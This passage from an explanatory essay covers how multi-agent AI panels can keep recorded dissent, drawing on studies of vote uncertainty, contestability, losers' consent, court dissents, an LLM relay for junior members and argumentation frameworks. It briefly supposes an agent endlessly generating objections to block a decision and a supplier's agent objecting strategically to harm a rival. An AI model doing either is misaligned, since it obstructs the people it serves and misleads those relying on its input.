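The better ranking has practical value. On one benchmark, a system that answers only when confident enough to be right 95% of the time could answer 66% of the questions with DiscoUQ and 40% with the vote share. But on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that the agents nearly always got right, DiscoUQ ranked answers worse than the vote share (0.766 against 0.796). In the most divided cases, a model that read all five responses and gave its own answer and confidence did better than DiscoUQ.

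### Questions without a checkable answer

These methods all need questions with known answers. AgentAuditor assumes that each question has one true answer and uses an answer key to build its training pairs. *Minority Sentinel* and DiscoUQ learn from labelled examples, and AggLM's reward depends on a checkable solution. Researchers also need known answers to count how often a method corrects a wrong majority or overturns a right one.

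On the five-agent compliance panel, a method that compares evidence might show that the security reviewer was right about the file, but there is no answer key for how much risk the company should accept.

*Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* is aimed at such value-laden decisions. It doesn't try to find out which side is right, but uses the agents' reasoning to choose what to do next. The system measures how similar the agents' reasoning traces are and whether enough of them reach the same conclusion. Crossing the two gives four states, each with a default action:

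| State | Reasoning | Conclusions | Default action | Test items | Human disagreement (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent agreement | Similar | Same | Accept the answer automatically | 24 | 0.638 |
| Divergent agreement | Different | Same | Accept it and keep the different explanations | 118 | 0.351 |
| Divergent disagreement | Different | Different | Seek more context or hold another round | 382 | 0.751 |
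| Convergent disagreement | Similar | Different | Send the case to a human | 76 | 0.782 |

The reasoning behind the last row is that agents who describe a case the same way but reach different conclusions probably weigh values differently, and more discussion won't change that. Agents who also describe the case differently may just lack information. Other rules can override the defaults, for example by sending any high-risk case to a human.

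DiscoUQ's results suggest the opposite for factual questions, where a late split between agents who had the same evidence was a sign that the majority was right. A system would therefore need to identify the kind of question before acting on a late split.

Nobody has tested whether the four default actions lead to better decisions. The last two columns come from a more limited check on 600 online comments, using five agents that ran on the same model but were told to apply different values. The researchers compared each state with how much human annotators disagreed about the same comments. People disagreed more where the agents' conclusions differed, which supports using the agents' votes to find contested cases.

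The check is much weaker evidence for the distinction between seeking context and calling in a human, since human disagreement in those two states differed by only 0.03. It also raises a concern about the state that the system accepts automatically, because people disagreed far more about those comments than about the ones where agents reached the same conclusion for different reasons. That figure is uncertain, though, with only 24 comments.

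## What other reasons are there to keep disagreement recoverable, and what speaks against it?

In most tests, using dissent to correct wrong majorities raised accuracy by only a few percentage points. But even if a recorded objection never changes an answer, it may help someone challenge the decision, make the losing side more willing to accept it, or show whose priorities prevailed. There are also serious reasons not to publish dissent, and some of Europe's highest courts do not publish it.

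### Grounds for a challenge

Suppose a bank uses a panel of agents to assess loan applications, and the panel refuses someone a youth loan because they are over 18. One agent objected that the rules make an exception for unemployed people under 25, but the rejection letter leaves this out. An applicant who has never heard of the exception probably won't appeal.

The argument from contestability starts from the premise that people should be able to challenge decisions that affect them. They need grounds to do so, and an institution that discards its internal objections discards grounds it has already found. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation supports the premise by giving people the right to contest decisions made solely by automated processes. However, the regulation doesn't specify a procedure, as Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contesting Black-Box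 AI Decisions*.

One proposal is a dialogue in which the institution has to justify its decision as well as explain it. "We considered your age" explains a rejected loan, but it doesn't show that anti-discrimination law allows the bank to consider age. The institution's representative speaks first and may assert that the rejection was right without giving a reason. The applicant can then assert the opposite, which forces the representative to give a reason, such as the age limit. The applicant can attack that reason's premises or offer a stronger argument, such as the exception for unemployed people under 25. The strongest arguments rest directly on the system's input, such as an identity card that gives the applicant's age as 26, but the applicant can dispute even these if the data are wrong. Whoever runs out of sufficiently strong arguments loses.

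This procedure also weakens the case for recording dissent, because it doesn't need a record of it. Dignum and colleagues treat the AI system, and even the organisation that uses it, as a black box with visible inputs and outputs. Applicants bring their own grounds for objecting, such as an employment record that the bank got wrong or a similar applicant who got the loan.

Recorded dissent therefore matters most when the grounds for contesting a decision lie in rules the affected person is unlikely to know or in material only the panel has seen. A customer of the company with the five compliance agents can't know that its file lacked evidence of encryption. The security reviewer's objection would show the customer where to look, but it would also prove that the company had been warned, which gives the company a motive not to keep the objection. Dignum and colleagues describe a framework but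 don't test whether it helps people contest decisions more successfully.

### Accepting a decision after losing

Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for the losing side's willingness to accept a decision as legitimate. This willingness seems to depend heavily on whether they consider the procedure fair. If seeing the range of views behind a decision makes the procedure look fairer, preserving dissent could make decisions easier for them to accept.

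*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 181 online workers in the United States. Each participant voted on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and priority for domestic job applicants. However they voted, the system told them that the decision had gone against them.

The researchers varied two things independently. About half of the participants had earlier given a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI about their lives and opinions. About half of all participants explored a display of other people's views before they saw the result. The display placed each interviewee on a chart by predicted support for the proposal and relevance of their experience. This second group had to open three profiles, one each from people with low, medium and high support, and could listen to recordings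 of them.

The table gives the effect of the display on people who had not given an interview, in standard deviations:

| Measure | Effect of the display | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the topics, by their own account | +0.93 | below 0.001 |
| Understanding the decision | +0.77 | below 0.001 |
| Trust in the outcome | +0.71 | below 0.001 |
| Willingness to abide by the decision | +0.34 | 0.06 |
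| Feeling heard | +0.29 | 0.06 |
| Actual change in support for the policies | +0.10 | 0.32 |

The display also improved most measures of how participants saw one another, such as respect and perceived rationality, but it did not make them more curious about others or more willing to talk to them.

The effect on trust is large, but it nearly disappears for people who had given an interview, whose trust rose by only about 0.18 standard deviations (0.71 − 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. Members of a deciding group, like the interviewees, have stated their views before they lose, so a minority report may reassure outsiders more than it wins over the dissenters. The interview did make people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations among those who never saw the display.

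A minority report also differs from this display, which showed personal experiences from people across the whole range of support. The comparison group saw only the vote, the decision and a brief justification, so almost any more information might have raised trust. Follow-up interviews suggest that reasons matter. One participant complained that majority support was "not a reason" for a policy and dismissed profiles that ignored opposing arguments.

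A more serious problem is that trust rose even though the researchers had fixed the result, choosing which profiles to display so that average support matched the outcome they were going to announce. An institution could similarly use a minority report to make an unfair procedure look fair. The experiment is decent evidence that showing people a range of views increases their trust in a decision, but not that the decision deserves that trust.

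### Disagreements that are not mistakes

Averaging helps when each position is an imperfect estimate of some true value, because the errors partly cancel. Suppose instead that one panel member would accept a 1% yearly risk of a data breach and another 5%, because they weigh privacy and cost differently. The average, 3%, isn't a better estimate of anything. It may be a sensible compromise, but someone who sees only "3%" can't tell that both members made concessions.

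Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, argue that merging positions into one recommendation can conceal "whose priorities prevailed". They also argue that different disagreements need different responses. Disputes about facts need inquiry, competing proposals need deliberation, and conflicting interests may need negotiation. A system that runs a fixed number of debate rounds and then takes a vote treats all three alike. One of their examples is a personal assistant that fits a user's work, family and other commitments into a busy week while negotiating with other people. The calendar may look neutral even if one person made all the concessions.

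The argument is sound within limits, but it is easy to abuse. Someone who has the facts wrong can avoid defending their position by calling the disagreement a matter of values. With AI agents, it may also be unclear whose values are at stake. If a developer tells one of five agents to put privacy first, a four-to-one vote partly reflects how the developer assigned the roles. Such a dissent should be recorded if the agent represents people who hold that view, and the record should identify those people.

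### Why some courts hide their disagreements

Judges decide questions of both fact and value, and legal systems differ on whether their dissents should be published. I-CONnect's *Dissenting from the Venice Commission on Dissenting Opinions* lists Austria, Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg and Malta as the only EU members that still prohibit judges from publishing dissents. The Court of Justice of the European Union also issues a single judgment without dissents, while the European Court of Human Rights and the International Court of Justice allow them. The article quotes a 2018 report by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, that describes a "growing trend" among constitutional courts towards allowing separate opinions.

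Both sides appeal to judicial independence. Kateřina Šimáčková, who helped write the commission's report, defends dissents as a way to protect independence and legitimise decisions (*Dissenting Opinions in Constitutional Courts*, 2021). But Azizi explains how secrecy can protect independence too (*Unveiling the EU Courts' Internal Decision-Making Process*, 2011). Judges at the EU's courts serve fairly short terms and may want to be reappointed. If their votes were public, a judge might hesitate to rule against the government that decides on reappointments.

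*Comment on Katalin Kelemen*, a reply to an article about the EU court, disputes this argument. Judges at the International Court of Justice can also stand for re-election, yet they publish dissents, so renewable terms don't make publication impossible. A single long term would remove most of the worry.

Secrecy may also make judgments worse. Diritti Comparati's *Opinion 2/13 of the CJEU* reports a common criticism that the EU court's reasoning is less clear and direct because the text is often a compromise. A group statement that an AI mediator writes to win everyone's endorsement could have the same weakness. But Azizi warns that publishing dissents might make the EU's courts slower, less persuasive and less widely accepted.

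Some evidence supports the worry about acceptance. The Loop's *The dilemma of dissent* describes a study by Øyvind Stiansen and a co-author that found good reasons for courts to keep disagreements private. A split vote may make people wonder whether the judges got the law and the facts right. This seems to conflict with the experiment on losers' consent, where seeing a range of views increased trust. Perhaps people expect their fellow citizens to disagree about the minimum wage but expect a court to know the law. If so, a published dissent would reduce trust more when an AI panel presents its decision as a finding of fact than when it presents it as a choice.

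Some loss of trust is appropriate, since close votes tend to be less reliable, as they were among Shu's code judges. A decision can also remain binding when its record shows that it was close, as court rulings do. Decisions become less final if every recorded objection gives someone the right to a new hearing. A reopen condition avoids this by allowing reconsideration only if a stated event occurs.

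### Speaking through a machine

A language model has no career to protect, although a developer can rewrite the instructions of an agent that objects too often. In a group of humans and AI agents, the humans risk more by objecting, particularly when they disagree with people who control their pay. A chat assistant can protect them by presenting their objections as its own.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* tested this with 96 people in South Korea, in 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups discussed which employee to promote or which contractor to hire. Written instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one. Participants believed that the seniors also decided whether the junior would get a bonus, but everyone received the same pay.

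Each group made one decision without AI and one with a GPT-4o assistant that joined the chat after every eight messages. In half the groups, the assistant only posted its own counterarguments. In the other half, it also relayed the junior's private messages, without the seniors' knowledge.

The table shows the juniors' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Juniors' rating | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
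|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The relay was meant to protect juniors, but it made them feel less safe. It may have encouraged them to write more (709 characters on average, against 578 without AI), but this difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and they didn't send more messages.

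Interviews suggest an explanation. Seniors often disregarded the assistant, and one admitted, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Nobody took it personally when the assistant's own argument got no response, but juniors who had used the relay watched the group ignore their views. They also had to wait for the assistant's next turn, and the conversation might have moved on by then. One junior asked who would be responsible if the AI's message changed the decision.

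Juniors were more satisfied when the assistant made its own counterarguments, probably because they were no longer the only ones to disagree. But about 80% of final decisions across all conditions still matched the seniors' preference.

Only 12 juniors used each version of the assistant, so the exact ratings are uncertain. The hierarchy also lasted less than two hours, and the worst that could happen was losing a small bonus. Anonymity might be worth more to someone who could lose a job. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, conclude that designers should treat anonymity and authenticity as separate goals. The relay hid the junior's name, but also the fact that a person held the view. A decision record could instead attribute the objection to "a human member". The experiment didn't test this, and in a group with a single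 junior, everyone might guess who it was.

### Standing aside

People who don't want to object openly can also let a decision pass without supporting it. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) models this as a game in which each member can support a proposal, stand aside or veto it, and the proposal passes unless somebody vetoes it.

The choice depends on how much the member likes the proposal, written h, which is negative for opponents. Supporting or vetoing in public has a cost Δ, a veto has an extra cost c, and the member gets a benefit b whenever the group reaches a decision at all. Compared with standing aside, the immediate gain from a veto is therefore

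G = −h − Δ − c − b.

A veto can also damage future cooperation. Members support the proposal if h is greater than Δ. Otherwise they veto if G is greater than the expected future loss, and stand aside if it isn't. With Δ = 0.5, c = 0.25, b = 0.5 and a future loss of 1, five members might choose as follows:

| h | Gain from a veto | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.25 | Support | Likes the proposal enough to speak for it |
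| 0.3 | −1.55 | Stand aside | Mildly in favour, but a public stance costs too much |
| −1 | −0.25 | Stand aside | Opposed, but a veto brings no gain |
| −2 | 0.75 | Stand aside | Would gain from a veto now but lose more later |
| −3 | 1.75 | Veto | The gain is greater than the future loss |

Without the last member, the proposal passes even though two of the remaining four opposed it, and a record that reads only "adopted by consensus" omits their opposition. The proposal would pass even if every member who responded had an h of −2.

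Recording each member's response helps, even if their reasons aren't recorded. Suppose a body has passed 100 decisions, and its records show that someone stood aside on 20 of them and that everyone actively supported another 30. The other 50 are unknown, so the share of decisions on which someone stood aside is between 20% and 70%. If the records showed only that the decisions passed, that share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

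Van Elteren and Kleshnina apply the model to meetings under the Antarctic Treaty, where any state with decision-making rights can block a measure. The meeting records are useful because they preserve objections. In 2022, China and Russia objected to the expansion of two protected marine areas. The United States then went back to the original areas, and the revised plan passed in 2024. The recorded objections show why the proposal changed, but the records don't show whether China and Russia supported the final version or only stood aside.

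A list of outcomes would hide much of this disagreement. The records describe only 7% of the study's 90 proposals for new arrangements as not agreed when first submitted. The meetings adopted 38% and mostly deferred the others or agreed on something less formal. Some of those deferrals may conceal opposition.

A decision record could let members stand aside and state their reasons, which would preserve an objection without blocking the decision. But not everyone would use the option. Van Elteren and Kleshnina cite Novak's finding that European ministers sometimes avoid putting their opposition on record because voters at home might blame them for losing.

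### Strategic and weak objections

Members may also exaggerate their objections. In van Elteren and Kleshnina's model, the member least willing to let a proposal pass determines how much the proposal can demand, however many others support it. If objections can block a decision, members can win concessions by exaggerating. Blocking can also protect existing arrangements. The Antarctic meetings immediately adopted 80% of proposals to revise existing arrangements, compared with 38% of new proposals, though the new ones may have been more ambitious. Much of the difference was due to delay. Among proposals that sought a formal measure and had a clear later outcome, 97% of revisions and 83% of new proposals succeeded within two meetings.

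An objection that is only recorded gives its author less power, but the author can still use it strategically. A supplier's agent might object to a rival's bid to damage the rival's reputation or to prepare for a lawsuit. Even a true objection can serve this purpose because, as Mirsky and colleagues note, someone can mislead others by disclosing only selected facts. Readers can allow for this if the record names the objector and the objector's interests. But the same information exposes a junior employee to pressure, so a record can't fully protect against both strategic objections and pressure on objectors.

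Honest objections can mislead readers too. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) warn in *Amplifying Minority Voices*, an early description of the relay system, that amplifying minority opinions without checking them may introduce new biases. If five independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the minority is right in only about 2% of their disagreements, so a reader who gave both sides equal weight would be badly misled. Lone dissenters in *Minority Sentinel*'s debates were right more often than that, but most were still wrong.

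Language models make weak objections harder to recognise because they can write a fluent case for almost anything. If a record reports the approval in one line and the objection in three polished paragraphs, the losing side looks stronger than it was. Including the vote count, the evidence for the objection and the majority's reply would help correct that impression.

### Records that nobody reads

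A complete record is of little use if readers ignore it, and many probably would, judging by Fulay and colleagues' data. Participants had to open at least three of the many profiles displayed, and they opened 4.04 on average. They were paid and had time set aside for the task, so a busy manager would probably read less. Long records also take more tokens to produce and process.

Making people respond to an objection may work better than giving them more to read. After seniors ignored the assistant in the relay experiment, the researchers suggested that each member write a short reply to a counterargument, or update a rating, before the group closes its decision. They haven't tested this, and members could still write empty replies. In the compliance panel, the four agents in favour would have to say where the file shows that the system encrypts stored data. If they couldn't, recording that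 would take only one more sentence.

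## How does an argumentation framework keep an objection that has lost?

Suppose one of the four approving agents has to answer the security reviewer's objection and finds an audit report showing that the system encrypts its stored data. This reply lets the approval stand. Many systems would then drop the objection, but an argumentation framework keeps both the objection and the reply, so a later reader can see that the approval depends on the audit report.

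### Arguments and attacks

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, set out to formalise an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". A framework in this theory has only two parts, a set of arguments and a list of which argument attacks which. It is easiest to picture as a graph, with a point for each argument and an arrow for each attack. The compliance case needs three arguments:

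- a: approve the architecture
- b: the file contains no evidence of encryption
- c: an audit report shows encryption

The objection b attacks a, and the reply c attacks b.

A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks a member. The set {a, c} is conflict-free, but {a, b} isn't. A set defends an argument if each of that argument's attackers is attacked by a member of the set. The set {c} defends a, because b is a's only attacker and c attacks b. A conflict-free set that defends all its own members is admissible. The set {a} is not admissible, because no member attacks b.

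The characteristic function F takes a set of arguments and returns every argument that the set defends. An argument without attackers needs no defence, so even the empty set counts as defending it. To find the grounded extension, the most cautious set of arguments that can stand together, a program starts with the empty set and applies F until the result stops changing:

F(∅) = {c}

F({c}) = {a, c}

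F({a, c}) = {a, c}

In the first step only c qualifies, because nothing attacks it. The second step adds a, because c defends it. The third step adds nothing, so the grounded extension is {a, c} and the approval stands.

The objection b has lost because c is in the extension and attacks it. But the calculation selects arguments without deleting any, so the graph still contains b, its attack on a, and c, the reply that defeated it.

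### A new fact reverses the decision

A year later, an engineer notices that the audit took place before the company replaced its storage system. This adds an argument d, "the report is out of date", which attacks c. The program runs the same calculation again:

F(∅) = {d}

F({d}) = {b, d}

F({b, d}) = {b, d}

Now d defends b against c, and nothing in the extension defends a against b, so the approval is no longer accepted. This didn't require the engineer to know about the original objection or the security reviewer to repeat it.

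| Newest argument | What it attacks | Grounded extension | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: approve | Nothing | {a} | Approved |
| b: no evidence of encryption | a | {b} | Not approved |
| c: audit report shows encryption | b | {a, c} | Approved |
| d: report is out of date | c | {b, d} | Not approved |

Dung says that d indirectly attacks a, because a chain of attacks with an odd number of steps leads from d to a. A chain with an even number of steps, such as the one from c to a, is an indirect defence.

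A 4–1 tally shows that two of the approving agents would have to switch sides to change the decision, but not what might make them switch. The graph with a, b and c shows that a new argument against a or c would overturn the approval if nobody could answer it, while more arguments against b would make no difference. A reader can turn this into a reopen condition, such as "reopen if the audit report proves wrong or out of date".

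Unlike the tally, the graph doesn't show that four agents approved. If all four cite the same audit report, c is still one argument. A system that also needs the votes has to store them separately.

Before anyone finds the audit report, the grounded extension is {b}, so one unanswered objection outweighs four approvals. The reviewer's colleagues therefore have to answer the objection, whereas under majority rule the reviewer would have to persuade at least two of them.

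### When the grounded extension is empty

Two arguments can also attack each other. Suppose d is absent and a second auditor reports unencrypted files. If this new argument, e, and c attack each other, every argument has an attacker, so F(∅) = ∅ and the grounded extension is empty.

Preferred extensions give a less cautious picture. A preferred extension is an admissible set that cannot take in any more arguments and remain admissible. There are two here:

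- {a, c}, in which the first report is right and the approval stands
- {b, e}, in which the second report is right and the objection stands

Dung's example is the "Nixon diamond", in which Richard Nixon is presumably a pacifist because he is a Quaker and presumably not one because he is a Republican. Each conclusion belongs to one preferred extension, and the grounded extension contains neither. An empty grounded extension therefore means that the recorded attacks settle nothing, not that the arguments are all bad or that the panel should reject the system.

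The choice between grounded and preferred extensions matters when a graph has loops. Dung proved that if no chain of attacks can go on forever, which for a finite graph means that it has no loops, there is exactly one preferred extension and it equals the grounded one. The original compliance graph has no loops, so its grounded and preferred extensions are the same.

With some loops, even the preferred extension is empty. Suppose the case for each of three suppliers attacks the case for the next, because A is cheaper than B, B is faster than C and C is safer than A. No case attacks its own attacker, and any two conflict, so none can be defended. Dung discusses a similar loop, a love triangle in a problem about arranging stable marriages, and argues that such a result need not mean the model has a bug. A decision-maker should still want to know whether the panel has found two defensible positions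 or none, and the grounded extension alone is the same either way.

In *Rashomon Memory*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) describe a system that can return the deadlock as its output. It is designed for an agent that has to remember events from several points of view. For example, the agent in charge of client relationships remembers an old 15% discount as an investment in trust, the financial agent remembers it as lost profit, and the risk agent remembers it as a precedent. When a user asks a question, each proposes an interpretation and may attack the others'. If one interpretation survives, the system returns it. If several survive, it combines them, and if they all attack one another, it reports the conflict. Reporting the conflict is probably the most honest answer to a question such as whether renewing the client's contract was a success.

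A deadlock can also be too easy to produce. In Dung's framework every attack counts equally, so a careless second audit can block a thorough first one. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, let only the more credible of two contradictory pieces of evidence attack the other. This prevents loops, but makes the decision depend on the credibility estimates. If the first report scores 0.7 and the second 0.6, the approval stands, and a reader who sees only the arrow from c to e can't tell how close the scores were.

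### Storing the attack as an object

In Dung's definition, the reviewer's attack is just the pair (b, a), with no author, date or explanation. A system meant to preserve dissent needs more than this, and developers sometimes call the solution a "first-class attack", a term with two senses.

In the first sense, the attack is an object in its own right, with an identifier and its own data. The Argument Interchange Format, a common format for sharing argument graphs, works this way. In the specification from ARG-tech (2011), a conflict between two statements is a separate node in the graph, and nodes can have attributes such as a creator and a date. The reviewer's attack might look like this:

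| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Attack 1 |
| From | b: the file contains no evidence of encryption |
| To | a: approve the architecture |
| Author | Security reviewer |
| Reason | The rules require proof of encryption before approval |

The objection b is a claim about the file, and the reason explains why that claim counts against approval. Someone who thinks the rules allow approval before proof can agree with b and still dispute the attack. Without the reason, a later reader might not realise that the attack could be disputed.

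### Attacking an attack

In the second sense, a "first-class attack" is one that can itself be attacked. Suppose the security reviewer reads the audit report and finds that it covers the main database but not the backups. This argument, f, doesn't contradict c, since the report does show encryption. But it is a reason to doubt that the report answers the objection, so f naturally targets the attack from c to b. If nobody answers f, that attack fails, and b stands and defeats the approval. The extension still contains c, because nobody has shown that the audit was wrong.

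By contrast, d, "the report is out of date", removed c from the extension. A record that stored f as an attack on c would wrongly show that the reviewer rejected the audit. That could matter if another team relies on the same report for the main database.

Modgil introduced attacks on attacks in *Reasoning about preferences in argumentation frameworks* (2009), mainly to represent preferences. If two arguments attack each other, a reason to prefer the first can disable the second's attack without denying its claim. *AFRA* (Baroni, Cerutti and colleagues, 2018; first published in 2011) gives the example of Bob, who has cheap offers for holidays in Gstaad and Cuba. He can take only one, so the two offers attack each other. Bob likes skiing, which disables Cuba's attack on Gstaad, but the Cuban offer is still just as cheap.

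Then Bob hears that Gstaad has had no snow for a month. He still likes skiing, and the offer still exists, so the news attacks the link between his preference and the choice. Modgil's framework doesn't allow this, because an attack on an attack can't itself be attacked. Baroni and colleagues allow any number of levels. In the compliance case, someone might reply to f that the backups are copies of files that the system has already encrypted. The audit still didn't cover the backups, but the gap no longer matters. This reply disables f's attack, which restores c's attack on b and therefore the approval.

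*On the Semantics of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (2020) describes a notation that suits both senses of the term. Every attack has a name, a source and a target, and the target can be an argument or the name of another attack. A database can also attach an author and a reason to each attack's name.

Attacks on attacks are not strictly necessary. Baroni and colleagues acknowledge that a program can translate them into an ordinary Dung framework, and that people can often avoid them by wording the arguments differently. If c had been "an audit report shows that all stored data are encrypted", the point about backups would attack c directly. The richer format is still useful because objectors often accept a fact but deny that it settles the matter, and the fact and the denial can then be recorded separately.

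Modgil's version, at least, has a technical drawback. Every preferred extension in Dung's framework contains the whole grounded extension, but this can fail in Modgil's, so a claim on the cautious list may be missing from one of the bolder positions. Checking whether a particular graph has this problem is coNP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast on every large graph. Dunne, Modgil and Bench-Capon proved in *Computation in Extended Argumentation Frameworks* (2010) that a program can still find the grounded extension efficiently.

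### Scores instead of verdicts

In the frameworks so far, a reply either defeats an objection or doesn't. Gradual semantics instead give each argument a strength between 0 and 1, so a reply can weaken an objection without removing it. *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* (Rago, Toni and colleagues, 2016) introduced DF-QuAD, one of the most popular methods. DF-QuAD also uses supporting arguments, which Dung's framework doesn't have. It removes a flaw in an earlier method, where an option with very strong attackers and no supporters could have a strength of 0, and adding one very weak supporter could make its strength jump.

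Each argument starts with a base score v, its strength before anyone attacks or supports it. If its attackers have final strengths s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, their combined strength is

A = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₙ).

The same formula gives the combined strength S of the supporters. If there are no attackers, A is 0, and likewise for S. The argument's final strength is then

v − v(A − S) if A is at least S, and

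v + (1 − v)(S − A) if S is greater.

Suppose the base scores are 0.5 for the approval a, 0.8 for the objection b and 0.6 for the audit report c. The calculation starts with c, which has no attackers:

c = 0.6

b = 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32

a = 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.34

Adding d, "the report is out of date", with a base score of 0.9 makes c fall to 0.06, b recover to about 0.75 and a drop to about 0.12.

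The two methods can give different results for the same graph. The grounded extension of a, b and c contains the approval, but the approval's strength of 0.34 would mean "no" in Han and colleagues' debate system, which also uses DF-QuAD and answers "yes" only if the final strength is at least 0.5. Even if the audit report, c, had a base score of 1, it would only bring a back to 0.5, because c can cancel the objection but doesn't support the approval.

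Supporting arguments can further raise a, but the result depends on how the system counts them. Suppose each of the four approving agents adds a reason with strength 0.3. Their combined strength, S, is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 0.76, and a rises to 0.72. If the four reasons are really one reason in different words, S is only 0.3 and a is 0.49. Approval then depends on whether the program recognises the repetition. This matters a great deal when the agents run on similar models and tend to offer the same reasons.

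### How a score loses the objection again

If the company publishes only "approval strength: 0.34", the objection is lost from the record. The same number would result from a weak objection of strength 0.32 that nobody answered, or from an approval that began at 0.34 and met no objection. Readers therefore can't tell whether someone should answer an objection, as in the first of these cases, or check the audit report, as in the original case.

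In an engineering design example from Rago and colleagues, designers choose between two ways to control a building's ventilation, and every argument starts with a strength of 0.5. One argument for automatic control is that elderly occupants need simpler settings. Three arguments attack it, including that the building is meant for young professionals, and under the DF-QuAD formula they reduce its strength to about 0.06. Automatic control ends up at 0.77, compared with 0.75 without the argument about elderly occupants. Nobody could tell from the 0.77 that the designers had considered elderly occupants and set their needs aside.

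An objection can also have no effect on the score. Cavatorta and Rago (2026), in *Argumentation for Common Ground*, note that DF-QuAD is not strictly monotonic, so a stronger or additional attack doesn't always lower the score. If one attacker already has a strength of 1, A is 1 regardless of the other attackers' strengths, so a second objection doesn't change the score, even if it is better founded.

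A system could publish how much each argument contributed. Naudot, Brännström and colleagues (2026), in *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles*, study ways to measure this for groups of arguments, such as everything that one agent said. The simplest is to remove the group and see how the result changes. For the approval's score of 0.34:

| Removed | Strength of a without it | Contribution |
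|---|---|---|
| b, the objection | 0.50 | −0.16 |
| c, the audit report | 0.10 | +0.24 |
| b and c together | 0.50 | −0.16 |

The separate contributions add up to +0.08, but the joint contribution is −0.16, because the report matters only as a reply to the objection. Naudot and colleagues, using a different scoring method, give a case in which two arguments each lower the result alone but raise it together. Contributions can therefore mislead readers who add them up. Contributions also leave out the reason, so "Security reviewer: −0.16" shows that the reviewer made a difference, but the reader still needs the graph to find out that the issue was encryption.

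The base scores need recording too, since whoever sets them has a lot of control over the outcome. If the approval had started at 0.74 instead of 0.5, it would have ended just above 0.5 with the same arguments and attacks. *The Inverse Problem for Argumentation Gradual Semantics* (Oren, Yun and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that determines whether any base scores would produce a desired ranking of the arguments. This has legitimate uses, but someone could use the same approach to justify a result they had already chosen. Starting every argument at 0.5, as Rago, Čyras and Toni do in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, removes this freedom and gives the approval a strength of 0.375 in the compliance case. However, it also treats a rumour and an audit report as equally strong until someone attacks one of them.

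### What the framework leaves open

None of these calculations tests whether an argument is true. Dung treats an argument as an abstract entity whose role depends only on its relations to other arguments. If someone replaced the audit report with "the supplier has a nice logo" and kept the arrow to b, the grounded extension would still contain the approval.

The framework also has no rule about who may add an argument, and the last unanswered argument wins. Even if the claim that the report is out of date is false, it blocks the approval until someone replies. An agent that wants to stop a decision could keep producing new objections, and a language model can do so with almost no effort. One way to limit the damage is to use the graph only as a record and let a vote or a responsible person make the decision. The graph would then show later readers that the panel approved the system despite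 an unanswered objection.

Mere doubt poses the opposite problem. Suppose the security reviewer suspects that the auditor did a poor job but has no evidence. Müller, Vesic and Yun (2026) point out in *Rejecting Arguments Based on Doubt in Structured Bipolar Argumentation* that most methods in Dung's tradition require a reasoner to accept every argument that has no attackers. Their example is the argument that a violin must be a Stradivarius because Alex says so. A listener might reasonably suspect that Alex knows nothing about violins, yet have no counterargument. The paper proposes rules that let an agent reject an argument if the agent doubts a premise that nothing supports. This seems closer to how dissent often works, and the reviewer's original objection was a doubt of this sort.

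An argumentation framework also needs a step that turns what the agents say into arguments and attacks. *ArgRE* (2026), a system for negotiating software requirements, represents proposals, critiques and refinements uniformly through attacks. In *Rashomon Memory*, language models write the arguments and choose the attacks. Sadowski and Chudziak stress that this step is heuristic and depends on the prompt, whereas the later calculation always gives the same result for the same graph. That calculation can't correct mistakes in the graph. If the model stores the reviewer's objection but doesn't record that it attacks the approval, and nobody has yet found the audit report, the grounded extension is {a, b}. The system then accepts both "approve" and "no evidence of encryption" without registering any conflict.

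How the model divides an objection into arguments also matters. Suppose the reviewer says that the file contains no evidence of encryption and that the access logs are incomplete. If the model stores this as one argument, the audit report defeats all of it, although the report doesn't cover the logs. The reviewer's words are still in the graph, but the complaint about the logs counts as answered.

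## What happens to an objection that only one agent raises when argument graphs are merged?

An argumentation framework can keep an objection only if the graph contains its attack, and agents may disagree about which attacks hold. The four approving agents might accept that the file contains no evidence of encryption but deny that this counts against approval. Their graphs would then lack the attack in the security reviewer's graph. Someone has to merge the five graphs into one before a program can calculate the grounded extension (the most cautious set of acceptable arguments), and this merging raises the aggregation problem again.

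### Voting on attacks

The simplest methods hold a separate vote on each attack. Every agent reports which arguments attack which, using the same list of arguments, and a quota rule keeps each attack that at least q agents report. Three quotas have names:

| Rule | An attack survives if | Votes needed among five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Any agent reports it | 1 |
| Majority | More than half the agents report it | 3 |
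| Unanimity | Every agent reports it | 5 |

An oligarchic rule instead keeps the attacks that all members of a chosen group report. If the group has only one member, the rule is a dictatorship, because it copies that agent's graph.

When the security reviewer loses a four-to-one vote on an attack, that may look like ordinary majority rule. But majority merging can also overrule everyone. Suppose three agents consider four arguments:

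- a: approve the architecture
- b: the file contains no evidence of encryption
- c: the access logs have gaps
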